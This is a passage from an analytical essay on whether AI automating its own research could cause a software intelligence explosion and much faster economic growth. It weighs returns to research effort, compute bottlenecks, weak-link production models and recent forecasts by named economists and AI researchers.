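Whether progress accelerates depends on r, the ratio of l to b, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between l and b. If l is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord notes that l is supposed to be at most 1 in this kind of model, because researchers get in one another's way. If l is 1 and r stays the same, a tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. If l is 0.5, it takes more than three and a half years. Progress still accelerates with these lower values of l, but the case that it does so within months is weaker.

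### Estimates of diminishing returns

The values of l and b are Ho and Whitfill's estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and compared it with estimates of how fast the field's software had improved. Their central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9.

Language models have the highest estimate, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which progress would fade after full automation.

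Paper counts are a rough measure of research effort, partly because ideas move between fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a technique that owes much to research on image recognition. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

Another estimate uses OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. The company's computing power grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85. If computing accounts for two thirds of research spending, total research effort grew at about 1.15 a year. Training efficiency in language models grew at about 1.1 a year, and dividing this by the growth of effort gives an r of 0.96, just below the threshold. OpenAI also benefits from academic research, where staff and computing power probably grow more slowly, so counting that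 work would probably lower the growth of effort and raise r.

The historical data also come from years when companies were adding chips very quickly, and some algorithms are useful only with a lot of computing power. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute but fairly small ones at low. Chan and colleagues therefore think r would be lower if the number of chips stayed fixed. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and one brilliant AI researcher might achieve what any number of mediocre ones could not.

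An estimate of r above 1 is compatible with discoveries getting harder. *From Grind to Grasp* (October 2026) explains that progress can speed up in calendar time even if each improvement takes more work than the last, provided that the work gets done faster. That can happen because more researchers can work in parallel and build on shared results instead of repeating them.

### Whether experiments need more chips

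Limited computing power is probably the most serious objection. AI researchers have to test their ideas, often by training models, and better software doesn't produce more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

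Ho and Whitfill suppose that research combines labour and computing power according to a standard formula in which computing has a weight of two thirds. If labour grows by 1% and the number of chips stays the same, research effort grows by only a third of 1%. This divides every estimate of r by three, so the range of 1.2 to 1.9 falls to between 0.4 and 0.6. By this calculation, AI would speed up research for a while, but the speed-up would fade.

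The limit is stricter if labour is a poor substitute for computing power. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a formula in which ρ measures how well one can replace the other. When ρ is −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers could make software progress only about 30 times as fast. If both inputs have equal weight, the exact limit is 2^(1/0.2), or 32. It rises to about 1,000 if ρ is −0.1 and falls to 2 if ρ is −1.

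With a fixed number of chips, a thirtyfold speed-up would be short. Suppose unlimited AI labour arrived all at once and b is about 1, as in the example by Chan and colleagues. Progress would start at 30 times today's pace but slow down as ideas got harder to find. Once software was 30 times as good, progress would be back to today's pace. By then the company would have made about 22 months of progress in six months, and afterwards it would improve more slowly than it does now unless it added chips.

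History gives some reason to doubt that the limit is so strict. The ratio of computing power to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude, and progress has not stopped for lack of either. This argument is weaker if researchers mainly need experiments close in size to the best current models, because those experiments have grown along with the supply of chips.

The disagreement is largely about how big an experiment must be to be useful. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* notes that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a company could run more of them on the same chips. But the same algorithms let the company train a more advanced model, and if experiments have to be a fixed fraction of that model's size, the company can run no more of them than before. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data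 suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They add that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Small tests may reveal little about what works in very large models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

Josephson's team at the University of Chicago wrote *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) in response to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves to superintelligence within a few years. They report that the improvements that help most at large scale are roughly the ones that take the most computing power to find and test.

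Cunningham and colleagues suggest why this pattern might not last. Companies expected more chips every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that work well on a fixed number of chips. A company with millions of AI researchers and a shortage of chips would have a strong incentive to look for them, though nobody knows how many exist.

### Work that AI speeds up unevenly

AI might also improve some parts of its own development much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which an AI system depends on two processes and needs computing power for both. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A is given by

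1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If two parts of the work start out equally efficient, and AI makes one a hundred times as efficient while the other stays the same, overall efficiency less than doubles. Some processes are also close to their limits. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the parts that haven't improved hold it back.

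There is little direct evidence on which research tasks will resist automation. Chan and colleagues cite a model of linked research sectors in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough can overcome the slowdown from tasks that are not automated. This shows that such tasks need not stop an explosion, but it does not show that companies will automate the other tasks fast enough.

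Training data may cause a similar imbalance. After 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. But in mathematics and programming, AI systems can attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. Much of AI research works this way too, since an AI system can change some code and measure the result. In fields such as biology, real-world feedback is slower and more expensive.

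AI could therefore become extremely good at improving algorithms while making much less progress at other work. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, this narrow acceleration makes AI software more efficient without accelerating economic output. They consider narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than an acceleration of all abilities. AI that excelled only at AI research also wouldn't be ready to run an industrial explosion.

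### The time one round of improvement takes

The equation treats progress as continuous, but an AI company improves its systems in rounds. It trains a model, uses it for research and then trains a successor. A large training run can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' example, the third doubling already takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks.

Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that if it has a minimum, software quality can't become infinite in finite time, however large the gain from each round. Reaching infinite quality would require rounds to shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period.

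He takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and then think twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings would be complete after four years. This works only if the researchers can also build each new generation of chips in half the time, which soon becomes impossible.

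Progress can still accelerate when the generation time is fixed, because each round can bring a bigger gain than the one before. Suppose a company retrains its AI every three months. The first round improves the software by 59%, as much as three months at today's pace, and later gains grow with A^1.39, as in the example. The software takes eight rounds, or about two years, to become 512 times as good, instead of 17 months. It doubles more than twice in the last of these rounds. The doubling time can therefore approach zero even though no round takes less than three months.

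Companies can improve AI without a full training run by refining a finished model or giving it better tools, and they can shorten the runs by training more efficiently. Chan and colleagues list these workarounds but say it is unclear how much they can achieve. Ord doubts that the fastest ones could sustain an explosion on their own, since each improves only a small part of the system and would soon stop producing gains.

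Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly go through several phases. At first AI improves exponentially at the pace of human research. Progress then accelerates as AI takes over the work and each round of improvement gets shorter. When the rounds can't get any shorter, AI improves exponentially again, with a much shorter doubling time, until it approaches some limit and levels off. This would make the explosion less extreme than the equation implies, but not necessarily slow. If AI research ran at ten times its present speed, each year would bring a decade of progress at today's pace.

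Estimates of where progress would level off vary widely. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over AI research. This equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate, which includes growth in computing power. The example by Chan and colleagues involves nine doublings, or less than three orders of magnitude, so it falls well within even the lower estimate.

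Improvements in chips could continue the process after software gains ran out. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold from 1971 to 2011 while the computing power of a chip grew a millionfold. Each doubling of investment came with nearly five doublings of computing power, a much better return than any estimate for AI software. But this loop needs new factories, so it faces the construction delays and supply problems that limit the growth of production.

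### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI already improves AI research enough to make progress self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

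Past data suggest that doubling training efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues take r to be 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The loop then sustains itself if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

They compare this with the gain between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and the more recent Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies in early 2025 found no clear productivity gain from AI, whereas engineers surveyed at Anthropic said that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. Reaching 15% a point would have required a more than ninefold increase.

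Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Productivity at individual tasks also overstates the effect on research as a whole, because labour is only one input. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. An average over 16 points could hide a larger effect from the latest models.

The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms as a whole improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the observed 9%. At 2.5-fold a year, the threshold would rise to 18%. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research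 computing used for AI programming had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Other measurements of the speed-up disagree, partly because they measure different things:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Controlled study of experienced programmers, early 2025 | AI made them slower |
| METR survey of technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times as productive, by their own estimate |
| Survey in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 4 times as productive, by their own estimate |
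| Code added per engineer per day at Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times as many lines |

Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and people may misjudge how much AI helps them. None of these figures shows how much faster AI itself is improving. Still, the self-reported gains have been rising, and AI systems have begun to help with decisions as well as programming. In comparisons of how to continue a research project, Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. Anthropic, however, reports that AI now does about a quarter of its research work with only high-level supervision.

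In an August 2025 survey that predates most of these results, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, asked forecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20%, and the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 8%.

Better measurements of r might not settle the matter either. Ord shows that whether growth heads towards infinity depends on returns over the whole course of an explosion, so measurements over a limited period can't confirm it or rule it out. He suggests companies also report how long each training round takes, since progress could become much faster if that time fell.

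## The case that hard-to-automate work keeps growth slow

Most economists expect output to keep doubling every few decades, even if AI improves quickly and speeds up research. Producing almost anything takes many tasks, and doing more of one seldom makes up for doing less of another. A hospital with perfect diagnostic software still needs someone to wash and feed the patients. Once machines do some tasks very cheaply, the tasks that improve slowly determine how much the economy can produce.

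In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) calls hard-to-automate tasks weak links. His example is that computers invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

The argument is compatible with rapid progress in AI. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, at which the economy would double every 14 to 18 years.

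### How a few tasks can limit output

Economists describe weak links with a production function in which output depends on the amounts of many tasks:

Y = (Σ αᵢYᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i, αᵢ is its weight and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term shrinks towards zero as the task becomes plentiful, and scarce tasks determine output.

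The formula is simplest when σ is 0.5, because the exponent is then −1. Suppose 90% of spending goes to tasks that machines take over and 10% to tasks that only people can do. If M is the amount of machine work, H is the amount of human work and both start at 1, then

1/Y = 0.9/M + 0.1/H

The table shows what happens as machine work becomes more plentiful while the amount of human work stays the same.

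| Machine work | Output | Share of spending on human tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 99% |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100% |

Output never exceeds ten times its starting level. Spending also shifts to the tasks people still do as everything else gets cheaper, which economists call Baumol's cost disease.

For other elasticities, free machine work raises output by a factor of

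(1/h)^(σ/(1−σ))

where h is the share of spending that went to the human tasks beforehand. The next table gives this limit for several values.

| Elasticity (σ) | 20% left to people | 10% left to people | 5% left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 125 | 1,000 | 8,000 |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1 or more, automating some of them can raise output without limit. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. At that value, making 90% of tasks free raises output 2.7-fold, or about 1.4 doublings. If machines took 30 years to take over those tasks, output would double about every 21 years during that period. After that, output would grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tasks.

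AI raises output only slightly when it takes over a small part of the economy. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so unlimited free software would raise output by 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work for free. If that work accounts for a third of output, output rises by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3.

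They base their choice of 0.3 on estimates, ranging from 0.3 to 0.7, of how easily capital can replace labour. Replacing labour with capital should be at least as easy as replacing one task with another. They also point out that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of business income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it that its share would have risen.

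The evidence on tasks themselves is less clear. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 and notes that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

### What automation contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti use the same kind of model to estimate how much American growth came from moving tasks from people to machines. A firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and people hardly do.

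They estimate that from 1950 to 2023, machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Capital received 35% of income on average, so this gap added about 1.3 points a year to total factor productivity growth, slightly more than the actual total of 1.2% a year. If firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, at least 87% of that growth would have disappeared, even if machines had improved just as fast. Machines would have kept making the same tasks cheaper, until further improvement added little to growth.

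These figures depend on estimates from ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti asked to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. By this count, machines did a third of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the estimated gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and most of the historical result disappears. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

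### A slow acceleration

The second half of the paper simulates the future. Research produces ideas, which improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, in research as well as in production, and the extra output pays for more research. Each doubling of research effort yields a third of a doubling in ideas, in line with estimates by Bloom and colleagues.

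If machines keep improving at the historical rate, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, a rate at which income doubles every 28 years. In the January version, output is 4% above its previous trend by 2040 and 19% above by 2060. The 2060 figure is 13% in the March version and 15% in slides for a talk Jones gave in May. A 15% gain over four decades shortens the average doubling time from about 35 years to 30.

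Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about the last few tasks. Machines might eventually do all of them, machines might never do some of them, or the share left to people might shrink towards zero without reaching it. These assumptions lead to very different economies in the long run, but practically indistinguishable ones for the next 75 years.

In the intermediate case, the long-run growth rate is

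Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself. With n at 1% and Φ at 0.95, growth eventually reaches 19% a year, a doubling every four years. The approach takes so long that it hardly affects this century. The figure is also fragile, since a Φ of 0.9 would give 9%, while growth would accelerate without limit if Φ were above 1. A slightly higher estimate of past automation would be enough to push it over that line.

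Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. In the May slides, where this scenario is labelled "Moore's Law everywhere", growth reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040, which shortens the doubling time to about ten years and then to under six. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The simulation starts around 2020 with growth of 4.7%, more than twice the actual rate, so these dates are too early if that speed-up is still to come. The explosion takes about 40 years because automating the remaining human tasks takes that long.

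The model implies that growth accelerates late, after a long period in which people would notice little in the aggregate figures. Doubling times therefore need not stay in decades forever.

### Acemoglu's estimate for the next decade

Daron Acemoglu's forecast comes from a simpler calculation. 梁 (2026) explains in *谁想体验一把集体失业？* that Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. He concludes that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. For example, a 15% cost saving on tasks worth 4.4% of output would give that result.

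The productivity gain is about 0.06 percentage points a year. Added to growth of 2%, it would shorten the doubling time from 35 years to 34. Acemoglu's figure for output is higher, at about 0.12 points a year, probably because better technology also attracts investment. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and arrived at 0.7 points a year, more than ten times his productivity figure. That would shorten the doubling time to 26 years.

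*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) attributes low estimates of this kind to two judgements about what AI can do within a decade. The first is that firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks. The second is that AI will save less on complex work than the measured cost savings suggest, because those come mostly from tasks that are easy for AI. The multiplication is also accurate only for small changes. If AI could do most jobs, the result would depend on σ and on where the displaced workers went, which the calculation leaves out.

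The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) applies similar reasoning to whole industries. It argues that doubling productivity in manufacturing, law and banking would raise output by only 20%, because they make up about 20% of the American and British economies. With an elasticity of 0.3 and no movement of workers, the gain would be only about 8%. But the article assumes that AI will do little for care, hospitality and construction, which amounts to assuming that capable robots won't arrive.

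### Recent forecasts as doubling times

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast is growth of 2.5% a year up to 2050. The median rises to 3.5% in a scenario of rapid AI progress, which they consider 14% likely. Their 80% interval for growth in that scenario runs from 1% to 7%, which is equivalent to a doubling time of between about 70 and 10 years.

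In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI outperforms every software engineer and can run a company as well as a competent chief executive, while robots do all the work in autonomous factories faster than people. Economists who still expected modest growth cited work that needs people, the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, and limits on energy and chips. Some expected people to leave the workforce, which would lower output.

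The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues in September 2026. In the modest one, AI makes output 1.6% higher in 2030 than it would otherwise be, and in the substantial one 8.3%. In the extreme scenario AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, output is 32% higher and growth reaches 15% a year. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say they are not predictions. Jones, one of the coauthors, has been a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, according to a note published with *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), a Chinese translation of one of his articles. He finished the article before the company approached him.

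| Forecast or scenario | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, economists' median | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4–5% | 14–18 years |
| Jones, "Moore's Law everywhere", 2040 | 13% | 5.7 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario, 2030 | 15% | 5 years |

Output that grows 15% in one year will double in five only if that growth rate continues. The Anthropic Institute's model stops in 2030 and leaves out advances in robotics, so manual work still limits output. Suppose cognitive work, manual work and capital each account for a third of output, the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and capital stays fixed. Making cognitive work free and moving everyone displaced into manual jobs would then double output. Without robots, growth of 15% might last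 for about one doubling, or somewhat longer if capital grew too.

In the model, AI also raises labour productivity by speeding up research, but by less than 1% by 2030 even in the extreme scenario, because physical tasks hold research back. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably an underestimate, since the model omits some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

### Moving workers to the remaining tasks

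The limits on output calculated above leave displaced workers with nothing useful to do. If they moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, there would be 1/h times as much human work, and the limit on output would rise to

(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

With 10% of tasks left to people and an elasticity of 0.3, output could then grow 27-fold instead of 2.7-fold. At an elasticity of 0.5 it could grow 100-fold, which is how Erdil and Besiroglu got their figure for automating 90% of tasks. Even if one task couldn't replace another at all, output could grow 10-fold. The same reasoning leads to Binder's claim that production could grow 20-fold with 5% of tasks left to people.

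The movement of displaced workers into manual jobs is a good reply to calculations that look only at AI's share of the economy. In Jones and Tonetti's example, where cognitive work is free and capital is fixed, the economic gain rises from less than a fifth to nearly half if displaced workers double the manual workforce. But Korinek and colleagues doubt that displaced workers could learn the remaining jobs quickly, since a software engineer may find it hard to become an electrician. In their extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030.

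The reply has less force against Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which already move workers to the tasks that machines can't do. In fact, this is where most of the growth comes from. If capital's share of income stays constant and people don't get better at their tasks, output per worker grows at the rate

x / (1 − σ)

where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The doubling time is therefore 1 − σ times as long as the share of tasks left to people takes to halve. By ChatGPT's count, that share has halved about every 40 years since 1950. With an elasticity of 0.3, this gives a doubling time of 28 years. If the share halved every ten years, output per worker would double every seven, and if it halved every five years, output would double every three and a half.

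The elasticity matters less here than the speed of automation. Lowering the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.1 lengthens the doubling time by less than a third, whereas automating at a quarter of the speed quadruples it.

By the same formula, the economists' forecast for rapid AI progress looks low. Growth of 3.5% a year requires machines to take over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, or somewhat more if people leave the workforce. That is only a little faster than the average since 1950, even though in this scenario machines can do nearly everything by 2030. If firms took another 30 years to put those machines to use, and the share of tasks left to people fell from 19% to 5%, output per worker would grow by more than 6% a year and double every 11 years. For growth to be only 3.5%, adoption would have to be much slower, or shortages of energy, chips and other inputs would have to cancel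 much of the gain.

The twentyfold figure applies if people still have to do a twentieth of the work they do now. There is less room to grow if they have to do a twentieth of all tasks, including those that machines took over long ago, because people have already moved out of four fifths of tasks by ChatGPT's count. Reducing their share of tasks from 19% to 5% allows less than a fourfold increase if tasks can't replace one another, and nearly a sevenfold increase at an elasticity of 0.3.

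### Industries that don't need the slow sectors

Another reply is that a weak link in one part of the economy doesn't have to hold back the rest. In Binder's calculation, capital-goods industries and their suppliers form a self-contained group that doesn't depend on nurseries.

Jones and Tonetti's model has a single good that people can consume, invest or spend on research, and making it takes every task in the economy. The model therefore doesn't allow one industry to keep growing quickly while another is held back by work that machines can't do. Jones and Tonetti include running a kindergarten classroom and caring for a patient with dementia at night among their examples of work that people may go on doing for decades. If machines never learn to run a kindergarten classroom, the model's output of machine tools eventually can't grow any faster than teachers' productivity. A model with separate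 industries would avoid this odd result.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of the task done also grows without limit, or when the value of one more unit of it does. Childcare may be a bottleneck for living standards but not for steel production. The paper assumes that some essential physical tasks are bottlenecks. Under that assumption, it shows that people keep working even with unlimited computing power if at least one of these tasks is impossible to automate at any cost.

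The reply succeeds against the claim that slow progress in care, teaching or entertainment would keep industry from growing fast. It doesn't show that people's lives would improve at the same speed, since they would still want those services. It also fails if any industry in the self-contained group needs human work that is hard to automate. Construction is the largest industry in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and it is on the Korea Times' list of sectors that AI will hardly change. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal, and an industrial economy would need electrical work and probably contracts. Whether the reply succeeds depends on whether a fairly short list of jobs, most of them physical, can be automated.

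### When machines could do the rest

Many of the slow forecasts assume only partial automation, or put full automation far in the future. Acemoglu's estimate covers a limited set of tasks, and the Anthropic Institute's scenarios leave out robots. Growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model too when machines take over every task. In the Chinese translation of his article, Jones writes that growth could exceed 5% a year, which would double the economy in under 14 years, if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links.

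Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones, argues that the dispute is about dates. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He thinks the model would give much the same forecast if it used his dates. After that, he expects energy and other physical inputs, rather than human labour, to limit growth.

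This argument is persuasive as a reading of the model but much less so as a forecast. Bayesian Investor's main evidence is the rapid rise in the length of task that AI systems can complete, which METR measures mostly on software work. He claims the trend extends to physical tasks and cites experiments with dexterous robots, but a robot that succeeds in a laboratory may be years away from doing the job cheaply and reliably. Jones's slides give the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after driverless vehicles completed a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

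Current productivity figures can't show when AI might speed up growth. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI's effect on American productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. Korinek and colleagues point out that small effects on jobs so far are consistent with both a future in which AI changes little and the early part of their extreme scenario. Almost all of the divergence between their three scenarios comes after 2027.

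## What decides whether AI labour goes to research or to the rest of the economy

The forecasts described so far disagree mainly about how much AI labour will go into AI research and how much into ordinary jobs. The split depends on which jobs AI can do, how much each job pays, and how much computing power is available. These factors affect one another. Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, for example, estimates that chips as powerful as a human brain could be rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, AI would be worth using for almost any job it could do. But Davidson adds that heavy demand might push the price up if chipmakers couldn't keep pace. At $100 an hour, AI would still be worth using in place of AI researchers, who are very well paid, but not for most office work. A shortage of chips would therefore favour research over ordinary jobs.

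### A company's choice between research and sales

Suppose an AI company has a fixed number of chips. It uses a share s of them for research and sells the labour of AI systems running on the rest. Research increases the efficiency of its AI at a continuous rate of √s a year. Efficiency would double about every eight months if the company used all its chips for research, and about every 17 months if it used a quarter of them.

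After T years, the company can sell this much AI labour, measured against what all its chips could do today:

(1 − s)e^(T√s)

The amount is largest when

√s = (√(1 + T²) − 1) / T

| How far ahead the company looks | Best share for research | AI labour sold at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5% | 1.02 |
| 1 year | 17% | 1.25 |
| 2 years | 38% | 2.1 |
| 5 years | 67% | 20 |

The best split depends heavily on how long the company can wait. For about the first two years, a company that puts 67% into research sells less than one that puts in 17%, but after five years it sells three times as much. AI companies can probably plan fairly far ahead at the moment because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, investors rather than customers pay for most of their spending.

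If the company instead wants to sell as much as possible over the whole period, the best share for research is about 6% for one year and 60% for five. If it could change the split over time and only sales at the end of the fifth year mattered, it would do best to use every chip for research until the last day and then sell everything, which would give 148 times today's AI labour instead of 20. No real company could go five years without customers, but the example shows why early AI labour might go into research even if nearly all of it eventually goes into production.

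The example assumes that the returns to research effort, r, are 1, so that a growing AI workforce just makes up for ideas getting harder to find. If r were higher, early research would be worth more. The example also assumes that the company keeps the full benefit of its discoveries. If rivals copied half of each efficiency gain and prices fell to match, a company looking five years ahead would act as if it were looking only two and a half years ahead, and would put 46% into research.

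The number of chips makes no difference in the example because the speed of research depends only on the share of chips used for it. If it depended on how many chips the researchers had, a company with four times as many chips would progress twice as fast at the same share. That company would put 38% of its chips into research instead of 17% when looking one year ahead.

The example leaves out that sales could also pay for more chips. Counting this would make early sales worth more and the best share for research somewhat lower. Governments could set the split by treaty, whatever companies preferred.

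The example also leaves out AI that learns to do new kinds of work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of AI research tasks that AI can do from how much research it produces with a given amount of computing power. The paper criticises simpler models for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. The example has the same limitation, because research lets the company sell more of the same labour but never opens a new market. Research would be worth much more than the table suggests if it could turn an AI system that needs constant checking into one that customers trust with a whole job.

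### Which jobs AI could take over first

Erdil and Barnett expect AI labour to go to ordinary jobs before research. They argue that any AI able to replace researchers could also replace most other workers, and that many of those workers' jobs are easier to automate. In their Epoch AI article, they look at 14 tasks that O*NET, a US database of occupations, lists for medical scientists. They judge that six of these, such as writing papers and applying for grants, need only abstract reasoning. But those six include only one of the five most important tasks. The other four are following safety procedures with toxic materials, testing the effects of drugs and microorganisms, planning studies and preparing tissue samples.

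Erdil and Barnett also asked GPT-4.5 to sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations by whether they needed only abstract reasoning, skilled use of a computer, or someone physically present. They conclude from the results that a lot of research involves handling physical objects or managing long, complicated projects. They expect AI to replace many shop workers, estate agents and IT staff before it can do all of that.

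This argument is a good one for medicine or chemistry, but it is much weaker for AI research, where the experiments run on computers. Even in medicine, the count of six understates what AI could do, because AI that can operate software and carry out long projects can do more than abstract reasoning. Erdil and Barnett treated the lack of these skills as an obstacle, and AI has since improved at both.

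Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate AI research before most other work. They report that the best AI systems can now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from seconds in 2023. The length of task that AI can complete has recently doubled about every three months. If that continues, AI could complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

Chan and colleagues call such extrapolations tentative. They also cite an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review. The paper went to a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference, so this is weak evidence that AI can produce important discoveries.

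Erdil and Barnett are probably right that AI that could completely replace AI researchers would be useful for many other jobs. It would have to make plans, use unfamiliar software, notice its own mistakes and work with colleagues to run a research project for months, and these skills are enough for much office work.

AI could be put to work on AI research first, even if it could already do everyone else's work, because other organisations may take longer to adapt. The *Takeoff speeds report* counts AI as readily able to do a task if organisations that made it a priority could adapt their work within a year. An AI company can use a new system for its own research much sooner. In Chan and colleagues' example of a software explosion, AI software doubles in quality nearly four times in the first year after full automation. If other businesses took that year to adapt to the original system, its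 maker would by then have one roughly 15 times as good.

Whether AI speeds up research before the rest of the economy might also depend on how easily it can check its own results. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve unusually fast at tasks with quick, reliable tests, including algorithm design, much of mathematics and programming. Banks and games studios employ programmers too, so AI could transform part of the work in many industries while leaving the rest unchanged. Both sides would then be partly right, because AI research and some ordinary work would both speed up early.

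### How growth models divide AI labour

Davidson's report was an early attempt to model AI's effects on research and GDP together. It focuses on the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. It weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. A task counts as automatable only if there are enough chips to run the AI needed to replace everyone who does it. If AI could do half of all cognitive tasks but there were only enough chips to run one copy, it would count as automating almost nothing.

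This measure suits the view that AI will mostly do production work. In the United States, research accounts for only about a twentieth of total labour costs, and AI research is a small part of that. An AI system that could do all AI research and nothing else would score far below 20%, even though it might be about to improve very quickly.

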